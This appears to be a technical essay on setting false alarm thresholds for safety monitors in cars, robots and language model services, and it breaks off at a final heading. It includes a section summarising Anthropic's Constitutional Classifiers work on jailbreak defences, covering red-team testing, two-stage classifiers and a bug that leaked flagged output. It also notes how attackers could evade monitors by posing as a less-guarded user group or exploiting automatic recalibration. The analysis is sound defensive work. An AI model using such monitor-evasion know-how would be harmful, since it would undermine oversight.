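A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame therefore means 108 flagged frames an hour on average. In a language model service, an exchange is one user message and the model's reply. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per exchange and flags are independent, the share of 50-exchange sessions with at least one false alarm is

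1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Flags are rarely independent. On the road, a shadow that causes a false flag in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If each false alarm lasts a full second, the driver experiences an average of 3.6 alarms an hour from the same 108 flagged frames.

Correlation between flags lowers the 4.9% share of sessions with a false alarm. Harmless users whose work looks suspicious, such as people who write security software, may trigger one flag after another. The average stays at 0.05 flags per session, so if each affected session has ten flags, only 0.5% of sessions have any. If the monitor flags either every exchange in a session or none, the share falls to 0.1%. Fewer people then see a false alarm, but those who do see so many that they can barely use the service.

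A false alarm rate depends on the length of time over which it is measured. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms that predict when automated driving will disengage. A threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate per short interval produced 5.3% per interval on new data, but it raised a false alarm in 10.0% of the longer windows made up of those intervals. Neither figure is a rate per driving hour. A threshold chosen for a 2% false alarm rate per window produced 2.3%, but the alarm caught only about a third of the disengagements and gave at least a second's notice of only a fifth.

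*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a run of consecutive alarms as one event, which is closer to what a driver would notice. It sets its thresholds to allow 0.5, 1 or 2 false alarms a minute. The researchers wanted to test a rate of around one an hour, but they had only 50 minutes of driving. If false alarms arrive independently, it takes about three hours of driving without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one an hour.

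A strict limit on false alarms per hour can make a monitor miss most of the events it is meant to catch. *BATON* (2026) tests models that predict when control will pass between a driver and the car's automation, using 16 to 17 hours of driving for each task. At one false alarm an hour, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of these transitions, depending on the task.

Smoothing the scores over time can reduce false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tests its monitor on 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator. The raw monitor flagged 8.29% of frames, equivalent to about five minutes per hour. Adding a filter over time with hysteresis, which raises a flag at one threshold and clears it only at a lower one, cut the rate to 0.98%, or about 35 seconds per hour. Engineers have to calibrate the threshold with any such filter in place, because the filter changes the scores that the threshold applies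 to.

Correlation between frames also reduces the effective size of a calibration sample. To allow one flagged frame an hour, the conformal rule requires 107,999 frames, almost exactly an hour of video. But that hour may show only one road in one kind of weather, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the frames are not exchangeable with those from a different drive. Treating each drive as one example and keeping only its highest score is safer. Then 99 normal drives are enough to limit false alarms to 1% of drives, assuming later drives are similar.

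*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots. It uses complete successful runs to set a threshold that changes as the task progresses, and limits the share of successful runs that raise a false alarm. This limit is guaranteed only for tasks in the calibration data. For new tasks, the paper relies on the observation that scores from successful runs look much the same as they do on the calibration tasks.

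### Seven laps of a taped circuit

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, set a threshold from very little data and then tested it on a real vehicle. The vehicle was a small rover that followed a track marked with coloured tape, steered by a neural network that received about ten camera images a second. Their monitor changes each image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the steering. The most effective change was to flip the image left to right, which should reverse the steering angle. If s is the angle for the original image and s′ the angle for the flipped one, the score is

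u = |s + s′|

A score near zero means the network is behaving consistently. The team combined the last ten scores, giving recent ones more weight, so that a single odd image would be less likely to trigger an alarm.

The researchers recorded 37 normal laps of one circuit and set the threshold 10% above the highest score from seven of them. They had considered fitting a standard probability distribution to the scores, which would have let them choose an expected false alarm rate, but the scores from some of the monitors they compared did not fit one. A conformal threshold needs no such distribution. If new laps are exchangeable with the first seven, the chance that a new lap exceeds their highest score is at most 1 in 8. The 10% margin lowers this chance, but calculating by how much would require more data.

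The flip check raised no false alarms on the 30 remaining laps. On a second circuit, with broken lines and an extra line inside the track, it raised false alarms in three of 35 laps, or 8.6%, which the paper reports as 10%. The second circuit may have been harder for the monitor, but the difference could also be chance, since even a true rate of 9.5% would produce no false alarms in 30 laps about 5% of the time.

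Mild disturbances caused far more false alarms. Ayerdi and colleagues recorded laps with slightly degraded images, small changes to the track or slightly worse steering networks, and the rover stayed on course in all of them. On the first circuit, the flip check raised alarms in 50% of the laps with degraded images and 53% of the laps with worse networks. On the second, it raised alarms in 44% of the laps with changes to the track, though there were only nine of those laps. The seven calibration laps contained no disturbances, so this increase did not show up in them.

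The same threshold also missed many real failures. When degraded images made the rover leave the track, the flip check raised an alarm in 35% of cases on the first circuit and 65% on the second. It caught every failure caused by a badly trained network, probably because those took longer to develop. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest a 20% margin where false alarms are especially unwelcome, but a higher threshold cannot catch more failures and may catch fewer. None of the disturbances was designed to fool the monitor.

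### A detector without a stated threshold

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster monitor for detecting attacks. It compares images from three cameras at two successive moments to detect disagreement between overlapping views or sudden changes over time. It then labels the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur from sound waves, fake objects added to the image, or coloured strips from electromagnetic interference.

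The researchers do not state a threshold. The network assigns each input to one of the four classes, which amounts to setting a threshold during training. About 60% of the training examples were attacks, so the network may flag far too many inputs on a road where attacks are rare. An operator could instead use the network's estimated probability of an attack as the score and calibrate a threshold on normal drives.

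In the test, the detector labelled all 4,450 examples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. Checking an example took about 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor, fast enough to examine every frame. The simulated cameras produced 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour. Zero false alarms in 1,780 normal examples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or roughly 120 falsely flagged frames an hour. That calculation assumes the examples were independent, but they all came from one route, so they were not fully independent. CyberDet, an older and larger detector, labelled 97.5% of the normal examples correctly, which would mean about 1,800 falsely flagged frames an hour.

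The test was also fairly easy. Sahu and colleagues trained on one simulated route and tested on another, with the same three kinds of attack in both, and the attackers did not know about the detector. A perfect score under these conditions shows that the detector can recognise attacks it was trained on when the route is new, but it does not give an operator a false alarm rate for rain, night driving or a real camera.

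### When conditions change

A threshold can become wrong without anyone changing it, because roads, weather, users and their requests drift away from the calibration data and the false alarm rate changes with them. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports 0.34 false triggers a minute for its driving monitor in ordinary city traffic and 7.5 a minute on an unfamiliar highway dataset. The exact ratio is unreliable because the city figure comes from two triggers in under six minutes, and the monitor processed the highway data at five times the rate. Even so, a driver would switch off a monitor that raised a false alarm every eight seconds.

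Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, show how drift weakens a conformal guarantee. With m calibration failures, their bound on the miss rate is

ε + 1 / (m + 1) + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. If the distance is 0.1, a 5% limit becomes at least 15%. The researchers note that nobody can bound the distance tightly without further assumptions, so the formula is more useful for explaining the danger than for measuring it.

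They also show that recalibration can take little new data. Their simulated aircraft used a vision model trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. To use it in rain, in snow and at night, they recorded 100 runs in those conditions and recalibrated the trigger for a safe controller without changing the vision model. In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed within the bound, and there were almost no false alarms for miss limits as low as 5%.

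An acceptable average can also hide a bad rate for one group. Suppose a language model service has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per exchange. The rate could be 0.05% for 95% of its traffic and 1.05% for the other 5%, which might come from people who write in a language that was rare in the calibration data. If flags are independent, about 2.5% of 50-exchange sessions in the larger group would have at least one false alarm, compared with 41% in the smaller group. Similarly, a car that drives mostly in dry weather could have an acceptable average rate but too many false alarms in snow.

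One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Luo and colleagues build on a form of conformal prediction that divides inputs into categories and gives a guarantee for each. Each category needs enough examples, so a service with ten language groups and a 0.1% limit on false alarms needs at least 999 harmless exchanges from each group. A group with a higher threshold will have more misses, and attackers may try to pass as members of it. Such deception is less of a worry when the groups are weather conditions, which a car can check with its own sensors.

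No fixed schedule for recalibration suits every system. The clearest reason to recalibrate is a change to the model, the monitor or the camera, since old scores may no longer mean the same thing. A new region, season or group of users is also a reason. Between such changes, operators can track the share of inputs flagged. A service with 100,000 harmless exchanges a day and a 0.1% false alarm rate should expect about 100 false alarms a day, usually between 80 and 120 if they are independent. A jump to 200 flags a day means either that harmless traffic has changed or that an attack has begun, and somebody has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to find out which.

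Automatic recalibration would skip that reading and could make an attack easier. Suppose a monitor keeps adjusting its threshold to flag 0.1% of traffic. If attacks grow to 0.5% of traffic, the threshold will rise until the monitor misses at least four in five of them. Operators should recalibrate only on traffic they have checked, and test the new threshold on held-out inputs before it replaces the old one.

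## Checking again before acting

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. An operator can instead keep a sensitive monitor and have the system check again before acting. The system can wait for more flags on the same scene, or it can send each flagged input to a slower, more accurate check. Waiting delays the response, and the slower check usually takes both more time and more computing power.

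### Three flags in a row

Suppose a camera monitor flags 1% of harmless frames. At 30 frames a second, that makes 1,080 false flags an hour, far too many for a car to act on. Now suppose the car acts only after three successive flags. If false flags are independent from frame to frame, the chance that three successive harmless frames are all flagged is 0.01³, or one in a million. An hour contains 108,000 frames, so the car would act on a false alarm about once every nine hours.

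A more general rule acts when at least k of the last n frames carry a flag. If p is the chance of a flag in one frame, the chance that n independent frames meet the condition is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of n. Putting the catch rate in place of p gives the chance of catching an attack within n frames. If the monitor flags 80% of attacked frames, a rule of three flags in five frames catches 94% of attacks within the first five. The stricter rule of three in a row catches only 72% in that time, because a single unflagged frame sends it back to the start. The looser rule pays for this with about 0.6 false alarms an hour instead of 0.1.

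These false alarm figures are much too optimistic because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. In the next table, the share of flagged frames stays at 1% and only the way the flags cluster changes.

| How false flags arrive | False alarms an hour under "three in a row" |
|---|---|
| Every frame independent | 0.1 |
| A flagged frame has a 50% chance of another flag after it | 135 |
| Flags come in bursts that last one second | 36 |

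In the last row every burst passes the test, so waiting for three frames removes no false alarms. A designer who multiplied the per-frame rates would expect one false alarm every nine hours, but the system would raise one every 100 seconds.

The frames have to be far enough apart to count as separate checks. If a shadow can make the monitor wrong for a second, the car needs frames taken more than a second apart, preferably from different distances or angles.

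Misses cluster too. An altered sign that scores just below the threshold in one frame will probably do so in the next twenty, so the 94% is too high as well.

### Adding up weak evidence

Counting flags throws information away, because a frame that barely misses the threshold counts the same as one that looks entirely normal. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for checking factory output, keeps a running total instead:

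S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln L(s_t))

L(s_t) is the likelihood ratio of the score at frame t, so the total rises with scores that are more common among attacks and falls with those more common among harmless inputs. The total cannot fall below zero, so an hour of ordinary driving does not delay the response to a later attack. The system acts when the total passes a limit h.

A monitor that outputs only flags can also use the test. With the rates above, each flag adds ln(0.80 / 0.01), or about 4.4, to the total, and each unflagged frame subtracts about 1.6. If h is 10, three flags within four frames raise an alarm. Two successive flags bring the total to 8.8, and it returns to zero after six unflagged frames. If frames are independent, this setting produces a false alarm about once every three hours and takes about four frames, on average, to catch an attack.

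The test is most useful when the evidence is weak but steady. Suppose every frame of an attack gets a score that is below the flagging threshold but three times as common among attacks as among harmless inputs. A rule that counts flags never acts, but the running total gains ln 3, or about 1.1, with each frame and passes 10 on the tenth, a third of a second after the attack begins.

That result depends even more heavily on independence. Ten independent frames with a ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the ten frames are near copies, the true combined ratio may be little more than 3, and a harmless sign with an odd sticker would pass the limit just as fast. Designers should therefore calibrate h on whole normal drives, like any other threshold for video, rather than use a formula that assumes independent frames.

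### What the wait costs in metres

A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres a second. The table shows how far it travels between the first flag and the last one the system needs before acting.

| Evidence the rule waits for | Delay | Distance at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successive frames | 0.07 s | 2 m |
| 10 successive frames | 0.3 s | 8 m |
| 30 successive frames | 1 s | 26 m |
| 3 looks, one second apart | 2 s | 54 m |

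Whether the car can afford the delay depends on how close the hazard is. If a stationary hazard is d metres ahead, the car moves at speed v and its brakes slow it at a rate a, then the longest it can wait and still stop in time is

d / v − v / (2a)

At 60 mph, with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 51 metres to stop. For an obstacle 60 metres away, the formula gives a maximum wait of 0.3 seconds. A car that waited a full second would hit the obstacle at about 36 mph.

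An altered speed limit sign usually allows more time. A sign that the camera can read from 80 metres stays in view for about three seconds, or 90 frames, at this speed, and the car does not have to respond before it passes the sign. The frames that arrive soonest are the least useful, though, because the car travels only two metres over three successive frames, and together they may provide no more information than one.

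While it waits to brake hard, the car can still ease off the accelerator or warn the driver at the first flag.

### Sending flagged inputs to a second check

A second check can use information that the monitor does not have. Suppose the monitor flags a share a₁ of harmless inputs and c₁ of attacks. The second check then confirms a share a₂ of the harmless inputs it receives and c₂ of the attacks. The system as a whole has

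false alarm rate = a₁ × a₂

catch rate = c₁ × c₂

The second check cannot catch an attack that the monitor missed, so the monitor's threshold should be low. A low threshold is acceptable because a flag alone now triggers only the second check.

In the invented road sign example from earlier, checking flagged signs against a map can cut the loss per million signs from about 3,000 units, with the better of the two single thresholds, to about 990. The example assumes one altered sign per million, a loss of 10,000 units for a miss and a loss of 1 for a false alarm. The system uses the more sensitive setting, which catches 95% of altered signs and flags 1% of untouched ones, and looks up each flagged sign at a loss of 0.01 units. Suppose the map confirms 98% of the flagged signs that were really altered and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms because its speed limit is out of date. The loss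 is then 690 units from misses, 200 from false alarms and 100 from lookups.

The 2% has to hold for the signs the monitor flags, which may differ from signs in general. A newly installed sign, for example, may be both unfamiliar to the monitor and missing from the map. If the map wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms, the total rises to about 2,790 units, of which they account for 2,000, and the result is hardly better than a single threshold. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, so a map or another kind of sensor may help more than a larger model trained on the same images.

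### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published error rates for two generations of such a system for language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded a model with two classifiers, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the model's output as the model writes it. They trained both on examples that another language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed harmful answers to most questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

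The paper's best-known results come from two versions of the system. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so nobody could have deployed it.

The team then built a version that was practical to run. They expanded the list of harmless content, used a smaller model for the classifiers and set new thresholds. They tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed false alarm limits on public collections of prompts. Under one limit, the false alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on conversations of several turns.

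On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It required 23.7% more compute. In automated tests with new jailbreaks, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. That is good evidence of a better trade-off, but the people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype did not test this version. Refusals also rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, a difference that the overall average hides.

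### A cheap first stage

The first of two main changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) was to replace the input classifier with one that reads the output together with the input, because some text looks harmless until a reader sees what it responds to. This exchange classifier was harder to get past but took about 50% more compute to run than the previous system.

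The team then added a first classifier that takes less compute. It screens every exchange, and the original classifier reads only what it flags. A first-stage flag sends the exchange to the second stage instead of refusing it, so the first stage can raise many false alarms. The team set the first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold using harmless conversations, so that the second classifier on its own flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of user conversations.

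The final system uses a linear probe as the first stage. A probe takes the internal numbers that the guarded model computes anyway and forms a weighted sum of them, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. The second stage is a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system refuses an exchange according to a combined score:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The first stage's score still counts after the second check. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. This difference probably explains why the combination caught more attacks than either one alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute.

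They compared four systems. Serious failures here are attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
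| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The second check mostly saved money. Going from one exchange classifier to two in sequence cut the computing cost by a factor of 5.4, though much of that came from newer models and software. False alarms barely changed, with refusals going from 0.038% to 0.036%. Refusals had fallen more in the previous step, when the classifier got more information by reading the input and output together.

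The final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when the system recorded its flags without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but the 0.38% is an increase in refusals per conversation, while the 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The improvement looks much smaller against their own version of the previous generation, which refused 0.073%. The 0.05% also counts all flags, so the false alarm rate may be lower if some flagged queries were attacks.

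Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. At the two-classifier system's failure rate, that many attempts would have produced between one and two failures on average. The result suggests that the large cost saving did not make the final system much weaker, but it does not show that the system is harder to break. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

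### Repeated evidence in text

The probe also uses repeated evidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probe produces a score at each one. A single odd token could push the score over the threshold and end a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 successive tokens during training. In service they use a moving average, which gives older tokens less and less weight and needs only one stored number:

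m_t = (1 − λ) × m_{t−1} + λ × z_t

Here z_t is the new score and λ sets how quickly the average responds to it. Unlike the cumulative sum, this average does not keep growing when weak evidence continues, so a long run of slightly suspicious tokens cannot trigger an alarm through length alone.

The team also had to adjust the training, because each example has one label for the whole exchange, even though a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those opening sentences as suspicious. The team instead weighted each token in proportion to exp(m_t / τ), where m_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. This gives little weight to the opening sentences of a harmful answer and a lot to a confident false alarm in a harmless one. In tests on past jailbreaks, averaging and weighting each let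 fewer attacks through than ordinary training, and using both worked best.

If a system is slow to act on a flag, some of a language model's flagged text may already have reached the user. Sharma and colleagues came across this problem by accident when one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had worked, but a software error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after it raised its flag.

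### One second in Tempe

A late response on the road can be fatal, and an unnecessary one is also dangerous. Both kinds of road failure described below depended on how much evidence a vehicle needs before it brakes, though neither involved an attacker or an adversarial score.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

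| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The label from the lidar changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The label becomes "bicycle", outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The label returns to "other", now partly in the car's path, and the system plans to steer around it |
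| 1.2 | 43 mph | The label becomes "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system starts a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. The car did not alert her when the suppression began. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

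The suppression took up 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Stopping from 43 mph at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared takes nearly 27 metres. The formula for the longest safe wait therefore gives a negative answer, which means there was no time to check anything before braking.

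Without the pause, the car would still have hit her under Uber's braking limits, but more slowly. Braking at the maximum Uber allowed from the moment the pause began would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, if the brakes could have reached full force at once. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was also designed not to brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

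The system also lost time before the suppression began. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision, and the formula allows a wait of more than two seconds from there. But the system discarded an object's tracking history each time it changed the object's label, so it could not use most of what it had recorded in more than four seconds of tracking. Without that history it often treated the woman as standing still, though the system could have worked out that an object was crossing the road without knowing whether it was a bicycle or a vehicle. A running total has the same problem if each new label resets it to zero.

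Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only make a crash less severe. It also made Volvo's original warning and emergency braking systems available while Uber's system was driving. Uber's engineers had previously switched them off, which the NTSB found had removed a layer of protection.

### Braking for nothing

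Phantom braking is hard braking for a hazard that is not there. The vehicle behind may then have to brake just as hard, and a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane becomes a hazard itself. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated complaints of phantom braking in Tesla and Honda cars and in heavy trucks.

According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, the regulator opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023. It had 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road, and some trucks stopped completely in their lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. Truck drivers have also told regulators about false braking set off by overpass shadows and by guardrails on bends.

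The eighteen complaints show that phantom braking happens and can be dangerous. They can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because many drivers never complain and the calculation would also require the hours or miles the trucks had driven. They also can't show whether the trucks' systems prevent more crashes than they cause.

A longer wait would probably prevent some of these events but make some real collisions worse. The shadow of an overpass may stay in view for a second or more, so requiring a detection to persist for a few successive frames would often fail to filter it out. A second sensor that responds to something other than brightness could help more, if its reading arrives in time.

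### Two tests for false braking

US rules for automatic emergency braking include a direct test for false alarms. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires cars and other light vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds to warn the driver and brake automatically before a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian. The test procedures are in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR).

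In the first false-activation test, the car drives at 80 km/h (50 mph) towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that road crews lay over trenches. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 millimetres thick. It may look like an obstacle to radar, although a car can safely drive over it. In the second test, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. A system that misjudged the gap might brake for one of them.

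Testers run both scenes with and without manual braking, which starts 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate or the dummy cars. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration from any manual braking, where 1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared. It still passes if it brakes falsely but more gently, or gives a false warning without braking.

The tests leave out most of the conditions in which drivers report trouble. The standard requires daylight and a straight, dry, almost level road, with no rain, fog or low sun ahead of or behind the car. The car does not pass under bridges or overhead signs, and nothing except the test equipment stands within 7.4 metres of its path. A car could therefore pass both tests and still brake for an overpass's shadow or for a guardrail on a bend. The truck drivers' complaints concern heavier vehicles than this standard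 covers, but shadows and guardrails are just as common on the roads that cars use.

The tests also don't measure how often a car brakes falsely per hour of driving. They cover two scenes, steel plates and gaps between parked cars, with one run of each with manual braking and one without. If each run were an independent trial, four runs without false braking would be consistent with false braking in up to half of such encounters. A car probably responds to a fixed scene in much the same way each time, so the runs are stronger evidence than that for these two scenes, but they provide very little evidence about others.

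The standard tests for missed hazards much more thoroughly than for false alarms. A car has to avoid stopped, slower and braking vehicles at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver and up to 100 km/h with it. Other tests, some in the dark, use adult and child pedestrian dummies. The braking system must also operate at up to 145 km/h, but both false-activation tests use 80 km/h. A manufacturer struggling to pass the collision tests could make its system more sensitive, and the false-activation tests might not reveal the extra false alarms.

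The standard also prohibits manufacturers from offering a general control that turns the system off, with exceptions for police vehicles and a few modes such as towing. This protects people from drivers who would switch the system off after one annoying warning. But it makes the false alarm rate more important, because an owner whose car often brakes for nothing cannot easily disable the system.

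### A deadline that may move

Carmakers have opposed the standard since NHTSA adopted it. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. NHTSA's reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but left the standard largely unchanged. The alliance's president said the standard would endlessly and unnecessarily frustrate drivers. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

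The alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month, after the new administration ordered a review of recent rules, and the case was still on hold in March 2026.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the deadline would move from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from September 2030 to September 2032 for small ones. That headline and Land Line's article both present the extension as decided, but the new dates come from a notice of proposed rulemaking. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule that changes it.

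The regulator's published reasons for the proposed delay mostly concern missed hazards. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in tests of 2025 model year cars, the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that the regulator might reconsider the requirement if someone can show that unexpected braking poses a significant safety risk. Showing that would take a count of false activations over a known amount of driving, which the standard does not require manufacturers to produce.

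## Fallbacks in vehicles and robots

A fallback is meant to keep a vehicle or robot safe while its main system is in doubt. It can only do so under three conditions. First, it must not depend on the input under suspicion. If the monitor has flagged the camera image, a controller that steers by the same image is no safer than the one it replaces. Second, the vehicle must be able to reach the fallback from its present state. A drone can land in a field but not on a busy road, and a car in the middle lane has to cross another lane before it can stop on the hard shoulder. Third, there must be enough time:

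t_detect + t_switch + t_manoeuvre < t_harm

The three terms on the left are the times needed to raise the flag, change over and complete the manoeuvre. The term on the right is the time left before harm occurs.

Handing control to a driver meets the first condition, because the driver can see the road directly, but it often fails the third. Braking to a stop in the lane needs little more than working brakes and can start at once, but it may leave the car somewhere dangerous, so designers also have to consider where the car will stop.

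### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have a standard fallback arrangement called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time, while a simple controller that engineers can verify stands by. A switch tracks the system's state, such as its position and speed, and hands over to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can still keep it safe. The complex controller may act for one more step only if every state the system could reach in that step lies inside the region.

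Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the switch checks the state ten times a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The car would then have covered 2 metres and would need another 29.4 to stop, so the switch has to hand over to the simple controller when the obstacle is about 31.5 metres away. This rule works without detecting whether the complex controller has made a mistake.

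The rule requires the car to know how far away the obstacle is. Ferreira and colleagues describe a version of Simplex for controllers built on machine learning, but warn that it is hard to adapt to machine learning that interprets images. In many practical settings, designers struggle to build even a simple controller that can work out the vehicle's state without such a model. If the flagged camera was the only source of the distance, neither the switch nor the simple controller has the measurement it needs.

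### Ten seconds' notice

When an automated car cannot or should not continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The risk is minimal only compared with the car's other options at that moment. Stopping on the hard shoulder is better than stopping in a traffic lane, but stopping in the lane may still be better than driving on without a usable camera.

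UN Regulation No. 157 sets a timetable for reaching this fallback in automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. The regulation has 57 parties and entered into force in January 2021, according to its treaty record (United Nations, 2020). In the text issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a "transition demand" is a request for the driver to take over. The table shows what happens if the driver doesn't respond and the car holds 130 km/h until it starts to brake.

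| Time since the demand | Event | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The request becomes more insistent | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on its hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | The car comes to a standstill, after braking at 4 metres per second squared | 524 m |

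For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route, the car must issue the demand early enough to complete this whole sequence before the event. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues the demand as soon as the system detects the problem. During the ten seconds the car may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. If a collision is imminent, the car can brake at full force without waiting for the driver.

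The regulation also allows a system to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which may let the car reach the hard shoulder. The system must monitor the driver and treat them as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. After the manoeuvre the system switches off, and the driver cannot reactivate it until the next engine start, even if a false alarm triggered the manoeuvre.

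This timetable suits a system that is about to reach a known limit. It works less well for a suspicious camera image, because the car has to drive itself for at least ten more seconds, possibly on the input that the monitor flagged. The car may skip the wait after a severe failure, but the failure of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation, and an altered road marking may not involve any broken part. Manufacturers have to declare which failures lead to an immediate manoeuvre, so they would have to decide in advance whether a high adversarial score should count as one.

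### Rules for cars without a driver

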